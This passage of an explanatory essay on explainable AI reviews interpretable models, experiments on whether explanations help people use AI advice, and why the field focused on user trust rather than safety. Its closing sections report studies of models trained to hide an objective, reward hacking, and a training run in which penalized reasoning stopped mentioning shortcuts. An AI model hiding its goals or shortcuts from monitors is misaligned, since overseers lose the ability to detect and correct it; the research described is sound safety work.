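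On tabular data, the best interpretable models are therefore about as accurate on average as the best black boxes, but the smallest interpretable models are often less accurate than the best ones. A judge could apply the three rules from memory, but nobody could do that with an EBM that has 20 curves, even though it is readable.

Rudin also offered a reason to expect that accurate simple models often exist. A limited amount of data usually can't single out one best model, so many models will fit it almost equally well. She calls these the Rashomon set, and if the set is large, it probably includes a simple model. This is a conjecture about typical datasets, and a small set could easily contain no simple model. The conjecture fits her experience of predicting electrical failures under New York's streets, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on fixed data. Reading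 the models exposed mistakes in the data, and correcting those improved the predictions considerably.

### Images, language and the cost of simplicity

Rudin's third step applies to data with meaningful features, and she accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for images and sound. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a list of rules about pixels would be inaccurate and unreadable. For language too, no rule list or set of curves comes close to the accuracy of a large neural network.

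For images, Rudin proposes building interpretability into the network. A prototype network compares parts of a new photograph with typical parts from its training images. It might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they are based on. The comparisons determine the label, which is an improvement on a heat map. But a deep network still computes the similarity, so a user can see that two heads matched without knowing whether color, shape or background made them match.

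Interpretable models also take more work to build. Finding the best short rule list or points system is computationally hard, and someone has to decide what "interpretable" means for each task. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months trying to build a points system by hand before an algorithm helped. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, found that methods designed to produce very small models took significantly longer to train. Rudin thinks this extra effort is small compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a hospital or a court.

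Companies may prefer black boxes, since they can charge for a secret score but not for a few rules that anyone can copy. Rudin proposed that for some high-stakes decisions the law should forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder proposal would require companies that sell black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This seems more practical, because it would force companies to try those methods.

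People can also misread an interpretable model. When Kaur and colleagues planted errors in census data, most of the data scientists missed them, including those using EBM-style curves. Angelino and colleagues warn that their rules predict charges but don't identify what causes them, so a court can't conclude from the list that a policy affecting young men would reduce crime. And if many models are equally accurate, a bank could refuse an applicant under one and accept them under another. Rudin considers this variety an advantage, because experts can pick the model that makes the most sense to them. But the bank's choice of model is then part of the reason the applicant was refused.

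### Should doctors rely on testing instead?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods are unlikely to give doctors trustworthy explanations for individual patients, and that hospitals should instead rely on rigorous validation, meaning tests of accuracy on new patients, including patients from other places. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor can't tell whether the network recognized the kidney or something else in the same spot, and is likely to guess. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* adds that doctors tend to read explanations as causes, and may then reject a good model because the explanation conflicts with what they know.

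Cinà, Röber and colleagues reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) that this is a false choice, because every medical model needs thorough validation whether or not anyone can explain it. They accept the point about kidneys but think it applies mainly to images. In health records, a feature such as blood glucose has a clear meaning, and a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason for the model's output. Explanations can also help developers discard an implausible model before they spend money on a trial. Like Rudin, they prefer a simple model when one will do.

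The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk supports the case for models that people can read. Testing it at a second hospital that also treated asthma patients more aggressively would probably have made the rating look correct, and a trial might have revealed the error only by harming patients. Someone who read the model could have found the error in minutes.

Validation is also much rarer in practice than the argument requires. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4 percent of machine-learning studies in high-impact medical informatics journals test their models on outside data. Published results can mislead as well. Rudin told Gulan in January 2026 that the test data for a supposedly near-perfect model for predicting whether embryos would implant included many easy cases that didn't need AI.

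The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, explanations are useful for auditing systems and catching their biases. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a doctor should also see an explanation when deciding how to treat a particular patient.

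## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Researchers outside DARPA's program also compared the decisions of people who got only an AI's advice with those of people who got an explanation too. With a few exceptions, the more careful experiments have found that adding explanations to the advice does not improve decisions.

### More trust and appropriate trust

Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, means rejecting correct advice. Suppose a loan officer gets 100 recommendations from the bank's model, 80 right and 20 wrong. The table gives invented figures for how she responds before and after the bank adds explanations.

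| | She accepts | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right recommendations | 70 before, 76 after | 10 before, 4 after (underreliance) |
| 20 wrong recommendations | 10 before, 16 after (overreliance) | 10 before, 4 after |

She now accepts 92 recommendations instead of 80, so her trust has risen. But she still makes 80 correct decisions. Before, she accepted 70 right recommendations and refused 10 wrong ones, and now she accepts 76 right ones and refuses 4 wrong ones. If the explanations had instead led her to accept 76 right recommendations and refuse 16 wrong ones, she would have made 92 correct decisions while still accepting 80 recommendations. Counting how often people follow an AI therefore doesn't show whether they trust it appropriately.

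In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues describe overreliance as the most common error in experiments on AI advice.

### Apartment prices and a readable model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested interpretable models on 3,800 online workers in four experiments. The workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom. Some workers saw the formula and others saw only its output, and some versions of the model used two features while others used eight. All versions made identical predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in the workers' answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

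In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely than other participants did. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better by copying the model.

The study also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued it an implausible $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who saw the model's formula corrected this mistake less than people who saw a black box. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

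In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, they warned some people that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model if they had not been warned, but the formula made no significant difference among those who had.

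The participants were laypeople using one simple model, so doctors or loan officers might do better. The experiments also don't refute Rudin's case for interpretable models, because the researchers had to read the model's coefficients to design an apartment it would get wrong. A readable model can help people who inspect it in advance even if it doesn't help those who use it case by case.

### When the person is as good as the AI

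Many earlier studies had reported that explanations helped. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in eight of them, the AI alone was more accurate than the people, with or without its help. In a test of SHAP, for example, anesthesiologists predicting low blood oxygen scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the system's explained predictions, while the system alone scored 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the AI is that much better, anything that persuades people to agree with it will improve their results, whether or not they understand the explanation.

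Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that LIME scored as most important. Workers earned bonuses for beating the AI, so copying it was not the best strategy.

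| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| The same, with highlighted words | 88% |

People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not improve the results further. For the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the net effect was close to zero, much as in the loan officer's case. Turek had concluded the opposite in his summary of DARPA's program, that explanations help more when the AI is wrong.

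Book reviews were an exception. For these, explanations improved accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and the researchers thought that seeing such obvious errors might have taught people to rely on the AI less.

The study also tested an adaptive explanation, which highlighted evidence for the AI's second-best answer as well as its first when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in the uncertain cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly; people who doubt the AI's answer still have to work out the right one.

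### Making people think first

If people accept explanations without reading them carefully, one remedy is to make them think. In medicine, checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) called such devices cognitive forcing functions and tested three of them with AI advice. In one, people had to click to see the advice. In another, they made their own decision first and could then revise it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear.

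For each photograph of a meal, the 199 participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI, which was right 75 percent of the time, suggested replacements and showed how much each would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. Whenever it was wrong, it had failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates in the photograph. It also listed the ingredients it had recognized, so a careful participant could see that one was missing.

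| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Explanations shown at once | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | (no advice) | 64% | 48% |

Overreliance clearly fell when people were forced to think, but on questions the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Across all questions, the two groups with explanations did about equally well, with 56 and 57 percent correct, compared with 42 percent for people without AI. The group forced to think must therefore have been less accurate than the other group with explanations when the AI was right, by roughly five percentage points.

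Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also gave them lower scores for trust and for wanting to use them often, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. People who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is a clearer sign of a conflict between preference and performance. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the forcing designs than those who don't.

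Everyone who got advice in this experiment also got an explanation, so the experiment is good evidence about how to present explanations but can't show whether people would have been better off with the advice alone.

### Fraud analysts at work

All these participants were online workers except the anesthesiologists in the SHAP study. That study had no group that saw the predictions without the explanations, so nobody could tell whether the predictions or the explanations had helped. Researchers at Feedzai, a Portuguese fraud-detection company, ran experiments that avoided both problems.

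*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on an online retailer's real fraud-detection system. A model scores each purchase for fraud risk, and the system approves the safest purchases, declines the riskiest and sends the uncertain ones to human analysts. Three of these analysts judged past purchases. With only the purchase data, they were right 62 percent of the time. When they also saw the model's score, they were faster but only 51 percent accurate. Adding explanations from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for models built from decision trees, raised accuracy to between 57 and 60 percent, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

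Half of the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, whereas the real figure was about 15 percent. It also counted every mistake equally. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, ran a new experiment with the same analysts, 500 purchases for each condition and the real fraud rate. Analysts could now pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they do in their jobs. The researchers measured mistakes by the money they cost the retailer:

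$$\text{share of revenue lost} = \frac{0.8 \times \text{value of genuine purchases blocked} \;+\; 3 \times \text{value of fraud approved}}{4 \times \text{value of all genuine purchases}}$$

The researchers estimated the weights, partly by talking to the analysts. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, because the retailer loses the item, pays a surcharge and attracts more fraud. Blocking a genuine $100 purchase costs $80, because the customer may pay another way but may also never come back. The 4 includes the customer's expected future purchases.

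The experiment also included two kinds of fake explanation. One listed features at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 51 |
| The same, with TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 |
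| The same, with LIME | 11.6% | 58 |
| The same, with random features | 9.0% | 56 |
| The same, with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 |

The times include ten minutes for every purchase passed to a senior colleague. The score made the analysts faster. None of the explanations significantly reduced the losses, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The analysts rated the information as much worse when the explanations were fake, but they made about the same decisions as they did with real ones.

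The real explanations did raise confidence. Analysts said they were sure of 36 percent of their decisions with LIME and 24 percent with only the score. But they passed on just as many purchases as before, so their behavior did not reflect the extra confidence either.

This is the most realistic of the experiments, but also small. At the real fraud rate, each condition had only about 75 fraudulent purchases, so a few expensive mistakes could have hidden a modest benefit. The three analysts also saw the conditions in sequence, so practice may have affected the comparison. Even so, the study gives a company no reason to expect these explanations to help, and they take up analysts' time.

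### The pooled evidence up to 2023

Single experiments disagree, so it helps to combine them. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by how widely individual scores vary. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a gain of 5 points.

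| | People with AI, compared with people alone | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|
| All results | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI with an explanation | +0.62 | −0.25 |
| AI without an explanation | +0.65 | −0.21 |

People did considerably better with AI advice than without it, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and more to which tasks suit people and AI working together.

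The analysis compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as using harder tasks. Each figure in the last column also has a margin of error of about ±0.2. A large average benefit is therefore unlikely, but the analysis could easily have missed a small one.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a g of −0.54. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

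### When checking is cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues think the negative results come mostly from the choice of tasks. In their view, people choose to overrely on an AI after weighing effort against reward, and an explanation helps if it makes checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task.

Suppose an AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, and a user would spend up to a minute of effort to avoid a mistake. Accepting its answers without checking is then equivalent to losing an average of 12 seconds per question. If solving the problem takes 40 seconds and reading the explanation carefully takes 35, the sensible choice is to accept the answer unchecked. But if the explanation allows a reliable check in 5 seconds, it makes sense to check. If the user would instead spend up to five minutes to avoid a mistake, the average loss from not checking rises to 60 seconds, and even the 35-second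 check is worthwhile.

Many experiments used tasks like the 35-second one. For instance, to check a written explanation of an answer about a passage, people have to read the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question themselves.

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. The AI suggested an exit, and some participants also got an explanation. Explanations did not reduce overreliance in easy mazes, which matched earlier research, but they did in hard ones. Explanations that were easier to check reduced it more, and people also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when correct answers paid more. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

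This is good evidence that explanations can work, but a maze is close to an ideal case, since anyone can see whether a path reaches the exit. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only insofar as they let someone verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation method. In a loan decision, for example, SHAP may attribute 0.30 of an applicant's predicted risk to debts, but the loan officer still can't check whether the applicant will default.

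Other researchers blame the explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues concluded that general-purpose methods like LIME and SHAP don't suit fraud analysts well and that researchers should develop methods for particular jobs. The analysts wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features related to their past decisions, and a screen that directed them to the relevant details.

Better explanations would probably help somewhat, but Bansal and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that they would help much. For the reviews, one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand, to find out how much high-quality explanations could achieve. With the beer reviews, 70 percent of the people who saw these explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence, but they were not significantly more accurate. The effort of checking the AI's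 answers seems to account for the negative results better than poor explanations do, because it also accounts for the cases in which explanations worked.

### Explanations in fluent prose

Language models can write a plausible argument for almost any answer, so they might make overreliance worse. Bansal and colleagues tested a similar situation with their law school questions, using arguments written by people. They adapted explanations of the correct answers from a test preparation book and wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong ones, so every answer the AI chose came with a reasonable-sounding argument. The AI was right 65 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone. People who read the arguments did no better overall than people who saw only the AI's confidence, and they did worse when the AI was wrong.

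Newer pooled evidence is a little more favorable, though the overall pattern is much the same. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find experiments with generative AI and extract their data. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

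This time, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. The researchers call the finding exploratory because studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways, and because they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. People can also gain over working alone just by agreeing more often with an AI that is better than they are. The explanations could therefore have helped people check the AI's advice or persuaded them to follow it, and distinguishing the two requires experiments that report results for right and wrong advice separately.

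Dividing the work, so that the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, went with better results on both comparisons.

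## Why did the movement aim at users' trust and not at AI safety?

The fraud analysts, anesthesiologists and online workers in these experiments each had to decide whether to use an AI's answer. AI safety is the prevention of serious harm from AI systems that fail, pursue the wrong goal or deceive their overseers, and people who work on it usually need to find out whether a model is dangerous. Explanations could help with both problems, but the XAI movement worked almost entirely on the first.

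### What a loan officer and an investigator need

Suppose someone tampered with the bank's network during training, so that it approves any applicant who lists a certain fictitious employer. Only one application in 10,000 lists it. The loan officer could use this network for years, with accurate explanations of every decision she sees, and never come across the flaw. Researchers testing the explanations would probably miss it too, because if they used 500 applications, there would be about a 5 percent chance that any of them named the employer.

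An investigator who checks the network before the bank uses it cares mainly about that one application.

| | Explanation for a user | Explanation for a safety investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Loan officer, intelligence analyst, refused applicant | Someone deciding whether a model is safe to use |
| What it explains | Usually one decision | The mechanism behind all the decisions |
| Success | Better decisions and appropriate trust | A flaw found, or good evidence that there is none |
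| Possible cause of a wrong explanation | The method simplifies or misdescribes the model | The same, or the model has learned to give reassuring reasons |

These differences affect what counts as a good tool. A tool that points to 50 suspicious parts of the network, 49 of them harmless, may still be very useful to the investigator, who can test them one by one. But a loan officer given 50 reasons for a refusal, 49 of them false, would be better off with no explanation.

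Researchers have to look inside the network to explain the mechanism. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 300 works, focusing on "inner" interpretability, which explains a network's internal components, such as its weights and individual units. They thought such methods were well suited to guiding manual changes to a network and reverse engineering it. In the bank's case, an investigator might find a group of units that respond to the fictitious employer, switch them off, and check whether the network starts to refuse those applicants. LIME and SHAP cannot do this because they use only inputs and outputs.

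In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this kind of success. They trained a language model to exploit known errors in the software that scored its answers, and to avoid revealing this. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, and the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams could search the training data as well as the network's internals, so the result is only partly evidence for methods that look inside a network. But scoring was simple, because each team either found the objective or didn't.

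The biggest difference is in the last row of the table. XAI researchers knew that explanations could be wrong, but they generally blamed the explanation method. Some had also shown that a dishonest developer could build a biased model whose explanations looked harmless. Safety researchers worry that ordinary training could produce a model that gives its overseers misleading reasons without any developer intending it.

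### A funder that wanted its systems used

DARPA funded XAI largely because it expected people to avoid opaque systems or use them badly, and it told Congress that users needed confidence in AI. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) put XAI in a budget project meant to make machines "trusted partners to human operators". The 2016 announcement also called the coming systems "artificially intelligent partners". Because DARPA expected people to work with these machines, it mostly asked how they could do so well.

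Budget documents are a somewhat biased source, because an agency asking for money emphasizes what the money will make possible. DARPA's announcement to researchers is better evidence of what it wanted from them, and it is more cautious. Appropriate trust includes distrust, and DARPA expected good explanations to help analysts catch false alarms and loss of accuracy. It also recognized that explanations could do harm, writing in its evaluation plan that a system's decisions and explanations would affect the user's performance "positively or negatively".

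DARPA's test operators came closest to a safety investigator's role, because their job required them to look for failures. DARPA pointed out that they would often meet conditions a system was not designed for, and it expected opportunities to use the systems in missions nobody had anticipated. But DARPA asked how to use the system in future missions, whereas a safety investigator also has to be ready to conclude that nobody should use it.

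At least two of the teams judged their work by whether it helped people find faults in AI systems. Oregon State counted how many of an agent's known flaws people found, and Carnegie Mellon built its tool to spot corrupted classifiers. DARPA wanted usable systems, which explains most of the program's measures, such as user satisfaction and task performance. But teams were also free to do safety-like work, and few chose to.

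### Assured Autonomy and safety guarantees

Assured Autonomy, DARPA's separate program for safety guarantees, had nearly as large a budget as XAI.

| Fiscal year | XAI | Assured Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $17.4 million | $15.7 million |
| 2019 | $18.8 million | $17.5 million |
| 2020 (requested) | $26.1 million | $25.6 million |

Both belonged to the same budget project, and together they accounted for nearly half of its $69.2 million in fiscal 2018.

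According to DARPA, existing verification methods worked only on systems that did not learn and that operated in well-understood environments. The Assured Autonomy program would extend them with mathematical proofs, tests in simulation and learning methods that respect safety constraints. A team might, for example, try to prove that a drone will never fly within 50 meters of a building. The plans for 2020 included monitors to detect when a system's surroundings no longer resembled its training data. The program also worked on assurance cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

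DARPA announced XAI in August 2016 and later described Assured Autonomy, which covered safety, as an outgrowth of XAI. Assured Autonomy therefore can't have been the reason DARPA left safety out of XAI's original design. At most, it made it easier to leave safety out in later years.

Assured Autonomy would also not have covered everything that safety researchers worry about. Someone has to state a safety property before anyone can prove that a system has it, and, as Doshi-Velez and Kim had pointed out, people often can't state everything they want from a system. A drone that keeps its distance from every building may still have learned the wrong goal for its mission. So a dangerous flaw could go unnoticed even if the explanation given to a user and an engineer's proof were both sound.

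### Refused applicants and regulated customers

Outside DARPA, much of the demand for explainable AI came from laws that protect individuals and from companies that had to obey them. European data protection law and American lending rules require reasons for individual decisions, and Amazon and IBM sold explanation software to customers bound by such rules.

A legal right to an explanation gives researchers a reason to prefer short explanations of single decisions to accounts of how a model works. The court in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case did not accept a complex formula as an adequate explanation, but someone investigating the model would want the formula. A letter saying that different data would have changed the result is nearly useless to an investigator, because it describes the model at only one or two points.

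The legal account fits counterfactual explanations well, since they came directly out of the debate over the GDPR. It fits the toolkits less well, because most people who used explanations were engineers debugging their own models. Debugging is much closer to safety work than writing a refusal letter is, because it succeeds when someone finds a fault. The engineer who caught the swapped patient measurements with the What-If Tool may well have prevented harm.

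But engineers were using the tools to look for ordinary bugs, such as swapped columns, missing features and accidental patterns in old records. Legal and commercial pressures can explain why companies talked about accountability, but the laws did not stop engineers from using the same methods to look for more serious faults. Companies had little reason to look for them while their models only scored loans and sorted photographs.

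### Classifiers and game players

XAI researchers had little reason to suspect the systems they studied of deception. DARPA's teams, for example, worked on classifiers and simulated autonomous systems. If a classifier labels a husky a wolf because there is snow in the photograph, anyone can discover this by altering a few photographs. The classifier cannot recognize that someone is testing it, and it doesn't explain itself in a way that could mislead the tester.

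DARPA took deception seriously in other work, but it expected the deception to come from people. In fiscal 2018 it spent $16.9 million on Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives, a program to help analysts compare rival interpretations of events when the data were "noisy, conflicting, and potentially deceptive". The problems that the same budget document lists for XAI are all failures to communicate. Most machine-learning systems gave no explanations, or gave ones that were too detailed, at the wrong level of abstraction or not meaningful to a user.

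Systems that pursued the wrong goal did exist by then. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (December 2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets over and over, never finishing the race. It repeatedly crashed and caught fire, but still scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

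The boat is a good example of a system with the wrong goal, but it also shows why explanations seemed unnecessary for safety at the time. Anyone could see the problem by watching the game, which was easier than looking inside the network.

Corrupted classifiers are a better counterexample, because their behavior on ordinary images doesn't reveal the flaw. Researchers were studying them by 2017, and Carnegie Mellon's team worked on them in DARPA's program. But there, too, the flaw came from an attacker and not from normal training. The strongest of the five reasons is probably the kind of system people were studying, because it applies to companies, lawyers and universities as well as to DARPA. Most people working on explanations did not think anything was missing from their goals.

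### Two agendas, seven weeks apart

The small community of AI safety researchers had its own agenda. In June 2016, seven weeks before DARPA's announcement, Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They were concerned with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that results from the poor design of real AI systems. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary cleaning robot:

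- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** people can't check everything it does, so it has to learn from occasional checks what it may throw away.
- **Safe exploration:** it should try new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
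- **Distributional shift:** habits that were harmless where it was trained are dangerous in a different kind of building.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not include explaining what a trained model does among its five problems. It mentions transparency only near the end, in a list of related topics that also includes privacy and fairness. DARPA's announcement did not cite the paper, although DARPA may have finished most of the text before the paper came out in June.

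The two agendas still overlapped. Distributional shift is essentially the problem DARPA described when it warned that test operators would face conditions a system was not designed for. Doshi-Velez and Kim cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in their 2017 paper and listed safety among the situations that call for an explanation. They argued that nobody can list every case in which a system might fail at a complex task, so testing alone can't establish that the system is safe.

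Some people and institutions were involved in both explainable AI and AI safety. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the safety paper, also worked on making neural networks understandable. In 2018 he and his colleagues published *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which combined heat maps with pictures of what a network's units respond to. The University of California, Berkeley led one of DARPA's teams, and from August 2016 it also housed Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studies AI safety.

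Explainability and safety researchers kept separate agendas mostly because they had different funders and expected AI to cause different problems. The safety researchers were also too few to have much influence on a program of DARPA's size. The separation between the two communities explains less, since researchers in each could easily have read the other's work, and some did.

### Later views of the split

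Räuker and colleagues, writing mainly from the safety side, argued in 2022 that people were deploying neural networks in the real world without a rigorous understanding of how they work. They also judged that interpretability research had so far been largely unproductive, and called for more work on diagnosing faults, debugging, adversaries and shared benchmarks to make the tools useful to engineers. Critics had been saying much the same about XAI since 2016.

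Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) came from language processing research, where people had studied the insides of networks for years. In *Mechanistic?* they traced how a separate "mechanistic interpretability" community formed alongside theirs. They found four meanings of "mechanistic". The strictest requires a claim about cause and effect inside the network, a looser one covers any study of a model's internals, a third refers only to membership of the newer community, and the broadest covers the whole field of interpretability. They thought the confusion reflected a deep division among researchers.

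Their history concerns language models, not DARPA's teams, so it is only indirect evidence about XAI. But it suggests that the division was as much between communities as between methods, because both sides were studying the same kinds of model.

In 2025, Zhang, Han and colleagues made a similar point about the mathematics in *Building Bridges, Not Walls*. They found that methods for crediting a prediction to input features, training examples or parts of the network rely on the same few techniques, such as changing something and measuring the effect, or calculating gradients. Grad-CAM, for instance, already uses gradients to weight a network's internal feature maps. If the techniques are similar, much of what XAI researchers learned about unstable scores and arbitrary baselines should apply to safety work. An investigator who credits a behavior to one group of units has to choose what to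 replace those units' activity with, just as a SHAP user has to choose what to put in place of a missing feature.

Safety researchers have also moved toward judging their tools by usefulness. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that they had turned away from trying to reverse engineer networks completely. They would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on tasks with a checkable result. DARPA had similarly planned in 2016 to measure whether explanations improved people's work. The remaining difference is the task, which for Nanda's team might be detecting a misbehaving model.

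### Reasoning that stopped mentioning the shortcuts

Many AI systems now produce explanations without any added method. A reasoning model writes out its steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Developers check these steps for misbehavior, either by reading them or by using software. For example, a monitor can catch a model that has to repair a program but writes that it will change the test instead. Safety researchers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking, as with the cleaning robot.

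Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) analyzes a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

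A developer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the training was working. Suppose a batch of solutions contained 100 shortcuts at the start, and the number rose in line with the signs that Google measured, reaching 126 by the end. The number of shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number left out would have risen from about 11 to about 46. The words about shortcuts fell much faster than the number of shortcuts mentioned, so the remaining mentions were probably also shorter or vaguer.

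Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The main run was small, and Google had to infer shortcuts from features of the solutions, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models.

Reasoning that mentioned a shortcut earned less reward, so training made such reasoning rarer, whether or not the model intended to hide anything. This accidental penalty had much the same effect that Lipton had feared from tuning explanations to satisfy people. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Google could detect the unmentioned shortcuts because it could examine the solutions separately, but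 a loan officer who reads a fluent explanation of a refusal usually has no second source to check it against.

Written reasoning can also be wrong without any such penalty. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) asked models questions such as whether one thing is bigger than another, then asked each question again with the two things swapped. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time, so at least one argument had to be a rationalization. The rate was 13 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7 percent for Haiku 3.5, but much lower for stronger models, at 0.14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04 percent for Sonnet 3.7 when it reasoned before answering. Even 0.04 percent is four cases in 10,000, which is more often than the bank's network encountered its fictitious employer.

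These tests did not measure how well a model could change its reasoning when pushed to. Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark for this ability did not exist yet.
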